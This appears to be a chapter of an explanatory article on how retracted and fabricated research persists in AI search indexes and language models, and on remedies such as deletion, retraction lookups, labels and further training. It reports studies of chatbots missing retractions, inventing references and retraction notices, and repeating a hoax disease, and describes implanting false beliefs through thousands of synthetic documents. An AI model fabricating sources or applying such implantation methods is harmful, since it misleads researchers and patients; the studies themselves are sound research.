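An operator can look up whether a search index contains a paper, without the statistical tests needed to check a model's parameters. Deleting an entry takes seconds. But a working index stores one paper in many places, and the model that reads from it can still draw on what it learned in training.

### From a document to an answer

An AI search tool pairs a language model with a search system, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Software collects documents by crawling the web or taking files from publishers and repositories. It cuts each document into passages of a few hundred tokens, because a whole paper covers too many subjects to match one question well. Neighbouring passages usually overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them. If passages are 500 tokens long and each starts 450 tokens after the previous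 one, the 8,000-token Harlow trial becomes 18 passages.

As in Bae and colleagues' filter, a small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. The index stores the vector with the passage's text and details such as the title and the DOI, an article's permanent identifier. When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the software scores passages by the same cosine as the filter:

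score = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ · ‖*p*‖).

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0 for the same question.

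The highest-scoring passages then go into the model's prompt. A large index holds too many passages to score every one, so the software usually links each vector to its nearest neighbours in advance and follows those links towards the vectors closest to the question's.

Because the tool retrieves passages and not whole papers, a warning in one part of a paper may never reach the model. A journal might add "RETRACTED" to the title of the Harlow trial and leave the results section unchanged. If the tool then retrieves the passage with the 41% figure but not the one with the title, the prompt contains the fabricated result and no sign of the retraction. A developer can avoid this by storing the paper's retraction status with each of its 18 passages.

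### What a deletion has to reach

Deleting the file that the operator originally downloaded does almost nothing, since the tool no longer uses it. These are the places where the paper can remain:

| What can remain | Why a simple deletion misses it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Other passages and their vectors | A search for one sentence finds only one or two of the 18 entries | Delete by document identifier |
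| Entries marked as deleted | Many databases hide an entry first and erase it later, because erasing it at once would break the links between its neighbours | Rebuild or compact the index |
| Replicas and backups | Other machines may update late, and restoring a backup brings the paper back | Keep a list of deletions and apply it after every restoration |
| Caches | The tool saves recent search results and answers to avoid repeating work | Clear the affected entries |
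| Generated summaries | A summary of the paper, or of a whole topic, has its own identifier | Record which documents went into each summary |
| Other versions | The preprint, the author's manuscript and the journal article can have different identifiers | Search for the title, the authors and distinctive sentences |

An entry that the database hides instead of deleting will not affect answers as long as the software keeps filtering it out, but it matters if the operator has promised that the stored copy is gone. A leftover vector is a smaller problem but can still be harmful, because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short passage from its vector.

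Copies held by other organisations are harder to remove. *How it works*, a guide to the preprint server Preprints.org, lists nine other services that carry its papers, including Europe PMC, Google Scholar and the research catalogue OpenAlex. Some hold little more than the abstract, but an abstract often includes the paper's main finding.

Preprint servers also handle withdrawals differently. Preprints.org took down the text of *Synthetic mRNA Vaccines and Transcriptomic Dysregulation* (von Ranke, Zhang and colleagues), kept the title, the authors' names and a withdrawal statement online, and notified indexing organisations. The biology server bioRxiv keeps a withdrawn paper in the article's history. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), other services pick up the change through their normal crawling, so the delay depends on how often they return to the page. If the authors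 later post a corrected version, the DOI leads to that version by default. A search index could therefore lose the corrected version if it deletes everything under the DOI, or keep an old copy of the withdrawn one if it treats the DOI as valid.

Some tools search the live web, often through another company's search engine, and have no index of their own from which to remove a paper. Their developers can only block the paper when the tool fetches it, and they have to recognise it at any address where it appears.

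Even a complete deletion can have a disappointing effect, because the next-best passages move up. Suppose a tool puts three passages in the prompt for a question about herbal treatments for migraine:

| Passage | Score | In the prompt before deletion | In the prompt after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow trial, abstract | 0.91 | Yes | – |
| Harlow trial, results | 0.88 | Yes | – |
| Review that quotes the 41% | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
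| Sound trial of feverfew | 0.79 | No | Yes |
| Health website that repeats the 41% | 0.77 | No | Yes |

Two of the three passages in the new prompt still give the fabricated figure. Neither comes from a retracted paper, so a check against a list of retractions would not exclude either.

### When the index is clean but the answer isn't

An operator might also delete the review and the website. The model could still give the 41% figure when the passages don't answer the question, because deleting documents from the index doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers often instruct the model to use only the passages, which makes this less likely but still possible. The model may also fail to mention the retraction. When researchers had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or questioned papers, none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a problem, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying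 retracted research papers, says study*.

The operator can usually tell which source is responsible, because the software can log every passage it places in a prompt. If the answer contains "41%" and no passage does, the model supplied the number itself, from its parameters or by guessing. As a second check, the operator can ask the same question with search switched off. Raeesi and Roed ran a similar check on models with an external database of facts.

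Deletion from an index is also far easier to check than deletion from a model's parameters. The operator searches the index for the DOI, the title and a few distinctive sentences. As with a search of a training corpus, finding nothing doesn't prove the paper is absent, but a second search with different words can find what the first one missed.

An outsider who can only ask the tool questions cannot confirm that the Harlow trial was removed from its index. If the tool doesn't cite the trial, the operator may have deleted it, other passages may have scored higher, or the index may never have contained it. The published tests of real tools all have this limitation.

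### Nine tools and fifteen retracted papers

The broadest of these tests is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026). Between June and September 2025, the researchers tried the free versions of nine tools on 15 papers from Retraction Watch's lists, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. They asked five questions about each paper, and asked each one twice:

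1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

A tool handled a paper correctly only if it answered all five questions correctly. On the first three, mentioning the paper without a warning counted as an error, as did vague wording such as calling a retracted paper "controversial".

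| Tool | Papers handled correctly (of 15) | Papers in an overview without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

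The last three, which are sold as research tools, did worst. In their overviews, Consensus and ScienceOS either left out nine of the 15 papers or marked them as retracted. Yet neither tool got any paper completely right, so for those nine they must have failed on the summary or on the direct questions about retraction. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that aren't regularly updated from sources such as PubMed, but the test can't confirm this. The researchers analysed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately because it covered only some of the papers. It did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retractions.

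The test covered only 15 papers, so the order of the general chatbots means little. By a standard calculation, ChatGPT 5's result is compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 75%, and Copilot's result with a rate of 11% to 52%. The gap between ChatGPT 5 and the research tools is too large to explain by the small sample, since the research tools scored zero, which suggests a true rate below about 20%.

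The overview scores are also ambiguous, because a tool that never found the paper got the same credit as one that found it and left it out. To check how much this mattered, the researchers later asked the overview questions about unretracted papers. The tools found the paper in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions of the tools, so the comparison is only approximate. One paper in the set, the 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, was retracted by the *New England Journal of Medicine* and republished in corrected form. A tool that cited the trial without a warning might have been citing the corrected version.

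The fifth question reveals the answer to the fourth, but only after the tool has answered the fourth. Thirteen of the 15 papers were medical. ChatGPT 4 chose the keywords for papers that had none, which may have favoured ChatGPT.

Labenbacher and colleagues also write that retracted information "cannot be removed from a trained LLM". Like Nguyen and Vuong, they give no argument for this claim. They recommend checking answers after the model generates them, which is sensible advice for makers of search tools, who may not have access to the model's parameters. But these makers can also remove retracted papers from the index, which may well be the source of a retracted paper that appears unmarked in a literature overview.

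### Questions built from retracted papers

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers more papers with a simpler test. The researchers collected 93 retracted stem cell studies and turned each one's conclusion into a question, "Which study concludes that …?" They put the questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3.

| Model | Answer used a retracted paper | Answer mentioned the retraction | Invented references |
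|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

One sentence in the study gives 53 instead of 69 for Grok 3. That must be a mistake, because Grok 3 and ChatGPT both used retracted papers on 59 of the questions. (The text also gives 47 instead of 46 for ChatGPT's mentions of a retraction.)

These questions ask for the retracted paper, so a tool that names it has answered correctly, and the first column does not measure misuse. The error is leaving out the retraction, which ChatGPT did in 28 of its 74 answers (38%) and Grok 3 did in 37 of 69 (54%). When ChatGPT mentioned a retraction, it also explained the reason and advised caution.

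DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but this doesn't show that its index is free of them. When Yao and colleagues asked the same kind of question about 20 papers in good standing, DeepSeek invented references for all 20. Grok 3 gave the right title for 16. ChatGPT identified eight of the first ten and gave links to relevant articles for the other ten. None of the three described any of the 20 papers as retracted.

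The study doesn't report whether web search was on. DeepSeek gave plausible titles that match no real article, as one would expect from a model working from its parameters alone. ChatGPT's links suggest that it was searching, at least in that part of the test. The difference between 74 and one may therefore be due more to access to documents than to how each model treats retractions.

Yao and colleagues argue that journals put a retraction marker on the front page of nearly every retracted article, so a model that can read the page should recognise the retraction regardless of when it happened. This holds if the tool opens the current page, but not if the index stored the article before the retraction or the search retrieves a passage from the middle of the article.

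Some of the same researchers had earlier tested ChatGPT, again on GPT-4o, with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three of those. Labenbacher and colleagues, however, say that in the same study ChatGPT used retracted papers without acknowledging their status in more than 70% of the prompts. The two accounts may count different things, but five cases out of 21 is about 24%, so the higher figure should be used cautiously.

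Companies have since replaced all the model versions tested. The results are good evidence that tools on the market in 2025 often missed retractions, but they don't reliably show how any particular product performs today.

### What toolmakers changed

The most useful evidence on cleaning an index comes from a before-and-after comparison. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 retracted imaging papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, and none mentioned a retraction.

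Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, said the company had lacked good retraction data "until recently". It began to combine records from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers instead of 18. The company may have made other changes in those two months, but the fall from 86% to 24% is consistent with better retraction data, and it came much faster than a newly trained model would have. Labenbacher and colleagues list the July 2025 version of Consensus, so their poor result for the tool may predate the full improvement.

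The other companies had done less. Elicit said that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was still gathering sources of retraction data. The Allen Institute said that its tool, ScholarQA, didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said that it doesn't claim to be 100% accurate.

A retraction check compares the documents in an index with a list of retracted papers, normally by DOI. Its reliability depends first on the quality of the list. Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review that he doesn't call Retraction Watch's database comprehensive, because an accurate one has to be compiled by hand and nobody has the resources to finish it. Publishers also use different labels, such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", for a wide range of problems, which makes the work harder.

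Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out that most academic search engines don't check retraction data when someone searches. About nineteen retraction notices appear each day, so a tool that updates its list once a month is missing around 285 of them on average, and twice as many just before each update. Looking up a handful of DOIs before the model answers would remove most of that delay with very little extra work.

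Even with a perfect list, matching by DOI misses copies that have another DOI or none. The Harlow trial's preprint would pass the check if the list contained only the journal article. A tool could group all versions of a paper by comparing titles, authors and text, then apply the retraction to the whole group. A person would still need to review uncertain matches, since authors often publish several papers with similar titles.

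### An invented disease

Bixonimania is a fake skin condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented to show students how false information gets into language models. Its supposed symptoms, sore eyes and pink eyelids, were attributed to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*, the team published two blog posts on Medium and two fake papers on a preprint server in 2024.

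The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), said that the condition affects about one person in 90,000. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), reported a randomised trial. All the authors are fictitious, and the first author's name means roughly "the lying loser".

The team left many clues that the paper was fake. *Bixonimania* describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. But most of these clues are in the methods and funding sections. The abstract calls bixonimania "a recently identified dermatological condition" and reads much like any other, except that it mentions skin types "Q and Z", which don't exist on the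 scale it uses. A search tool that retrieved only the abstract would have given the model what looked like a fairly normal medical finding.

Chatbots were soon describing bixonimania as a real condition. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they suggested pigmentation disorders and eventually bixonimania.

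The dates may help explain how the first answers arose. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's statement to 13 April 2024 and says the paper came out on 15 March. But the preprint server received the first paper on 15 April and put it online on 26 April. Only the blog posts, which began in mid-March, were public when Copilot answered.

Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how training data works, and points to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Four weeks is very little time for posts to reach a chatbot that way. Training the larger Olmo 3 model to predict text took 47 days, not counting the time its developers spent preparing the corpus. Copilot is part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so it more likely found the posts by searching the web. If so, deleting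 them from Bing's index would have removed the claim from its answers. Answers that chatbots gave a year or more later could have drawn on either training data or a web search.

A false document is also more likely to reach the prompt when it is about an invented word. A fake paper about migraine may be left out because there are thousands of real ones to choose from, but in early 2024 a search for "bixonimania" could find only the team's own texts. Similarity search returns the closest passages it has, and a high score doesn't mean a passage is true.

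Other researchers then cited the fake work in a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus*, which described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. She doesn't give measurements, but a tool that ranks journal articles above blog posts would respond that way. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. *Nature* published its report on 7 April, and three days later Preprints.org withdrew the second paper, which had been online for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content that does not represent valid scientific research".

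Months after the withdrawal, at least one web search index still held the full text of *Bixonimania* under another version of its address, with the trial's results and no withdrawal notice. The stored page includes a message that readers are "already at the latest version". An AI tool that searched that index could still retrieve the paper as an ordinary preprint.

According to *AI was told about a fake disease and it didn't take long* (Reid, 2026), some chatbots were casting doubt on the condition by late April 2026. The evidence is anecdotal, and the companies may have corrected this one well-publicised error by hand. But chatbots with web search could also have improved without that, because a search for the disease's name now returned news stories about the hoax as well as the fake papers. If so, the new documents in the index let chatbots explain who had invented the disease and why,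 which deleting the fake papers could not have done.

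## Labelling a paper as retracted instead of removing it

Chatbots could explain the bixonimania hoax once they could find documents about it. A developer could similarly leave the Harlow trial in a model's parameters and try to make sure the model never presents the finding without mentioning the retraction.

### The case for a label

A journal that retracts a paper normally keeps it online and marks it as retracted. Labelling the paper as retracted in a model follows the same practice, while removing it goes further. Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot to comment on a draft that cites the Harlow trial. The chatbot can warn the student if its model has learned of the retraction, but not if the trial has been removed from the model. In that case, it will probably treat the citation like any other it doesn't recognise. If the student pastes in the abstract too, the chatbot may even praise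 the trial for being randomised, having 212 patients and finding a large effect.

A label can also include the reason for the retraction, which matters because a model should answer differently about a plagiarised paper than about one with invented data. If the journal reinstates the paper, a label is easier to undo than a removal. It is also easier to check, because anyone can ask the model about the paper and see whether the warning appears, whereas an auditor confirming a removal has to show that nothing from the paper remains in the model.

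A label is useless if the model repeats the claim without it. Most people whom the 41% figure could mislead will ask which herbal remedies help with migraine, without mentioning the Harlow trial. A model could correctly answer a question about whether a journal has retracted the trial and still recommend sea buckthorn to everyone who doesn't ask. For labelling to work, the model has to mention the retraction whenever it repeats the claim, which is much harder than storing one more fact about the paper.

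*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a score that fits this standard. It penalises a system for using retracted work without a warning, but not for discussing a retraction neutrally. Evaluators could calculate it using records from Retraction Watch and Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs. Labelling is not enough in the rare cases where the journal takes the text down.

### Whether models know about retractions

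In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had attracted unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted or withdrawn about 70% of the papers, and most of the rest had a correction, a replacement or an expression of concern. The model, GPT-4o mini, could draw only on its parameters and the pasted text. The team asked it to grade each paper 30 times on the scale from Britain's national research assessment, where 4* means "world leading". They didn't ask about retraction "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall explained in Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

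None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a correction, and 73% of the papers averaged 3* or better. The model's cut-off date doesn't explain this, because only eight of the papers were first seriously criticised after that date.

Asking the model to grade a paper shows only whether it mentions the information unprompted. In a follow-up, the team took 61 findings from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

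| ChatGPT's verdict on the finding | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not established | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

Two thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable, and ChatGPT endorsed 12 of the findings all ten times. Not all of these answers are errors, since a retracted finding can be true and other studies may support it. But ChatGPT was certainly wrong, for example, to accept that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, because the only fossil of the species is a forgery. The journal retracted the paper in 2012.

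There were only five findings that ChatGPT doubted every time. Three were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Many other texts dispute claims on these subjects, and OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful with them, so the doubt probably didn't come from the retraction notices.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three models could recognise retracted papers without web access. The 161 papers came from the same collection and were all retracted before October 2023, and the models' training data extended at least nine months past that date. OpenAI's GPT OSS recognised 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%). All three recognised 14 of the same papers, when less than one would be expected by chance, so they had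 learned something about these retractions in training.

When the models explained a retraction, they usually got at least part of the reason wrong, and they almost never gave the right volume number. Gemma 3, for example, attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

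The recognition rates may be too low, because the prompt told the models to answer from the paper's "title and abstract". Many of the wrong answers said that the provided text gave no sign of a retraction, as if the models had only checked that text. Asking what else they had learned about the paper might have produced more correct answers. However, the papers were much better known than most retracted work, which should have raised the rates.

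Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 sound articles from eight MDPI journals. The models gave no usable answer about half the time. They wrongly labelled an article as retracted 28 times when given the title and abstract, and 55 times when given the full text. Some of these answers included an elaborate invented retraction notice. One contained an accusation that the authors had copied text, equations and figures, along with the name of a journal that had not published the article.

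The models rarely flagged sound papers as retracted, but retractions are also rare. If two papers in every thousand are retracted, 100,000 papers include 200 retracted ones. At their average rates, the models would correctly flag about 30 of these and wrongly flag about 57 sound papers, so only about a third of the flagged papers would really be retracted.

A test by Konradin Metze and colleagues produced far more false accusations. According to Retraction Watch, they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which were retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions in the site's ranking. Another 50 were papers of his in good standing, and the remaining 32 were by other people called J. Boldt.

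On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, which suggests that they relied partly on Boldt's reputation. Three months later, the researchers tested seven of the chatbots again. This time some answers called papers "worth double-checking", a hedge that Metze considered useless in practice. Labenbacher and colleagues found with nine tools that web search doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

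### What a pasted title and abstract can show

A model can use a retraction mark if the user pastes it in. Three articles in Thelwall's set of sound papers turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models had the full text, they gave the right answer in eight of nine cases. (DeepSeek R1 missed one despite the word in the title.)

In a similar accident in the 2025 study, the team pasted the retraction notice in place of the abstract for two papers, and dropped both from the results when they noticed. These papers averaged 1.01* and 1.13*, close to the bottom of the scale. In Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*, the librarian Elizabeth-Marie Helms asks, "What is 'retraction' to a Large Language Model but another token?" Judging by these two papers, including the retraction notice in the prompt is enough to change the score.

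A copy from before the retraction has no such words. The Harlow trial's abstract would look the same as it did in 2022, because invented data can read like real data. A model also can't work out from the content whether a journal should have retracted the paper. When Thelwall asked the three models to look for clear errors of method in the MDPI articles, they reported some in most of them. Gemma 3 did so in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the alleged errors didn't exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

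### Why a notice may not attach to the claim

The retractions of such prominent papers probably appeared many times in the training data. Thelwall suggests that models usually lose this information, or store it in a way that a title and abstract don't retrieve. Both explanations are plausible given how training works.

If the corpus includes a notice that reads "The editor has retracted this article because the data are unreliable," training on it makes the model more likely to produce those words. It does little to make the model less likely to complete "sea buckthorn reduces migraine attacks by" with "41%", because the notice doesn't contain that phrase. No step in training compares the notice with the trial. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a study of how models judge sources, points out that developers train models on unordered documents with no information about where each came from. A model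 also rarely processes two documents on the same subject together, so a contradiction between them can easily have no effect.

Word order also matters. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. Many retraction notices put the status before the paper's name, as in "Retraction: Sea buckthorn extract for migraine". A model trained on that title might name the trial when asked for retracted migraine studies, but omit the retraction when asked about the trial.

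The notice is also heavily outnumbered by the dozens of texts that repeat the 41%, and Hsiao and Schneider found that few later citations acknowledge a retraction. A model can't learn from a retraction label that is missing, and the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, whom Horizons also quotes, blames journals and universities for being reluctant to mark retractions properly. She says even people struggle to find them as a result.

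### Marking the text before training

If the retraction notice and the paper are too far apart in the corpus, a developer could add a short label, such as "Retracted:", to the start of the paper before training. The model then has the label as context for every prediction. The software calculates the loss as usual but leaves out the label's own tokens.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10%, because models trained only on labelled text did worse on unlabelled questions. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on standard tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

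The labels also made the model easier to steer. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. But scrambled addresses worked in training too, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly help the model to group documents by source. A "Retracted:" label could therefore teach a model to group retracted papers together without teaching it to rely on them less.

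A model can learn that a label means "unreliable", at least in a small experiment. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model trained on statements about who each alias stood for, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, or tags. After one tag, the statement always agreed with the answers (an alias for Cleopatra went with the answer "queen"). After the other, it never did.
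2. The model trained on new statements with the same two tags, but with no questions and answers to show which were right.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model used the statements with the reliable tag more, although nothing in the second stage showed that they were better. One interpretation the researchers offer is that the tags had come to mean something like "the following is true" and "the following is false".

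However, the difference was small, and the first stage showed that a model can still absorb a statement marked as unreliable. Answers were slightly worse with false statements than with no statements, probably because the alias and the wrong name appeared side by side. A sentence such as "The Harlow trial falsely reported that sea buckthorn cuts migraine attacks by 41%" could strengthen the link between sea buckthorn and 41% in the same way.

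The tag's position mattered too. A tag placed after the statement made no difference to how well the model could name the person behind an alias. A language model processes text from left to right, so by the time it reaches a label at the end of a paper, it has already made its predictions about everything before it.

A model would also have trouble learning what the label means from retracted papers. In the experiment, the effect weakened as the link between tag and truth became less reliable. Many retracted findings are correct, and others are false but widely repeated as true. In both cases the rest of the corpus agrees with the paper, so the model is unlikely to learn to treat the label as a warning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li that marked the trustworthy text instead, which helped. A developer could mark papers in good standing, but would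 still have to decide which papers to mark.

Another difficulty is that users' questions don't come with labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages. With short prompts, models trained on labelled text were worse at inferring what kind of text they were dealing with than models trained without labels. The models trained with labels caught up when prompts were longer, but most questions to a chatbot are short.

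Labelling a paper as retracted works only if the journal retracted it before the model was trained. The label also doesn't cover the reviews and health websites that repeat the 41% figure.

### Further training on the retraction

If a paper is retracted after a model has been trained, a developer can train the model further on documents about the retraction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this kind of training can change what a model treats as true. They implanted false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents as if it were true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

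The model used the wrong temperature even in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven. Its answers usually still matched the implanted facts when the prompt warned that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Only facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, were easy to dislodge.

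This is encouraging for labelling, because the retraction of the Harlow trial is true and plausible, and facts that seemed plausible to the model beforehand were easier to implant. But the researchers didn't test retractions, and a single notice would be far too little. Implanting a fact typically began to work after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of one description was enough for the model to answer direct questions, but it applied the fact much less in other tasks. The developer would therefore need thousands of different documents in which people advise on migraine, compare remedies or plan trials, and treat the Harlow data as worthless.

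It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The experiment on tags had a different result, but there the model had first trained on thousands of examples in which one tag was right and the other wrong. A respectable name in a document apparently doesn't have the same effect. An official notice from a journal may therefore influence training no more than a blog post that repeats the claim.

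The cost is moderate. Slocum and colleagues paid between $16 and $80 to generate the documents for one fact, depending on the model that wrote them. At that rate, documents for all 6,844 retraction notices of 2025 would cost between $110,000 and $550,000 and contain about 137 billion tokens. Training on them, along with the same amount of ordinary text, would cost roughly $20,000 at the smaller Olmo 3's training speed. A developer could save most of this by covering only papers whose findings the model repeats. However, the researchers usually implanted one fact at a time, and thousands implanted together may not work as well.

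In early versions, training also made the model bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. The researchers reduced this by adding the ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a special marker.

*ScienceMeter* (2025) measured a more serious side effect, the loss of what a model had learned from other papers. It compared five ways of updating a model with new computer science papers. Three used further training on the papers' abstracts, one put the abstract in the prompt, and one did both. The researchers tested whether the model could identify which claims a given paper supports and generate such a claim itself. An answer counted as correct only if the model was also confident.

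The best method for preserving old knowledge kept 85.9% of the claims that the model had previously got right and lost or distorted the rest. The best method for learning new claims got 71.7% of them right, and the best result for predicting the claims of future papers was 37.7%. No method did best at all three. When the models had to state a claim themselves, they were about three times as likely to become confidently wrong as to become unsure.

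These tests added papers and didn't withdraw any. A retraction should be a smaller change, because it alters one paper's status and adds no new findings. But the model has to connect that status with a particular title and claim, which is the kind of link *ScienceMeter* tested. Labelling a paper as retracted does more harm than good if it spoils what the model has learned from several sound papers.

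### Editing the stored fact

A developer could try to change the fact directly in the parameters with the editing methods described earlier, which replace one answer with another. Models can withstand thousands of these edits, so the number of retractions isn't necessarily an obstacle.

A bigger problem is that the method handles one subject and one answer at a time, while a retraction takes several connected statements to explain. An edit could change the status of the Harlow trial from "published" to "retracted", but this would leave the link between sea buckthorn and 41% in place, since it is a separate fact. If the developer edits that link instead, there is no correct figure to replace 41%. The right answer is that the trial provides no evidence, and that a journal retracted it because the lead author made up the data.

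Slocum and colleagues had the same difficulty with AlphaEdit, one of the best editing methods. They split each implanted story into single-sentence facts that the method could handle. The edited models often picked up one part or consequence of the story, but didn't apply it consistently in other tasks or keep to it when challenged. An edited model might therefore state correctly that the Harlow trial is retracted, but still use its result to rank migraine remedies.

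### Looking up the status when answering

The remaining option leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a paper comes up in a question or a draft answer, software finds its DOI and looks it up in a database of retractions. If there is a match, the software adds the paper's retraction status and the reason for the retraction to the model's prompt, or attaches a warning to the answer. Chauhan notes that a system can't give retracted evidence less weight if the retraction is missing from its context.

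For a named paper, searching Retraction Watch's database is far better than relying on the model's memory. Thelwall took the 161 retracted papers from a collection built on that database, so a title search there should find nearly all of them, while the models found at most 29. Gaps in the database would matter more for obscure papers. A lookup can also take effect on the day the notice appears, and the developer can reverse it just as quickly.

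In *ScienceMeter*, putting the information in the prompt had mixed results. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method preserved 99.1% of the model's old knowledge when the task was to judge whether a paper supports a claim, compared with about 89% for further training. It preserved only 42.9% when the model had to state a claim itself, compared with about 85% for training. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse with the prompt than with training even at judging claims, apparently because extra text confuses smaller models more easily. Having separate software attach the warning to the answer may therefore be safer.

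A user who insists that the Harlow trial is sound might also persuade the model to drop the warning in its prompt. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a model with a false fact in its prompt used it in a wide range of tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The comparison is imperfect, because the model was right to give up a false fact, and a real retraction comes with a notice that the software can link to.

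The main weakness of a lookup is that it needs a title or DOI, and the model's answer may contain neither. This can happen when someone asks about herbal remedies and the model recommends sea buckthorn from memory. Asking the model for its source is unreliable because models sometimes invent references. The model might also name a review that repeats the 41% figure, and a lookup would not flag that review because it has its own DOI and has not been retracted.

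The software could also search for the claim itself. A developer would list findings from retracted papers, each with the reason for the retraction and a link to the notice, and the software would compare every draft answer with the list. Bae and colleagues' filter already matches sentences by meaning, but it checks questions and responds with a refusal, while this software would check answers and respond with a warning. Developers could feasibly write this list, since GPT-5 extracted claims from retracted papers for SciUnlearn.

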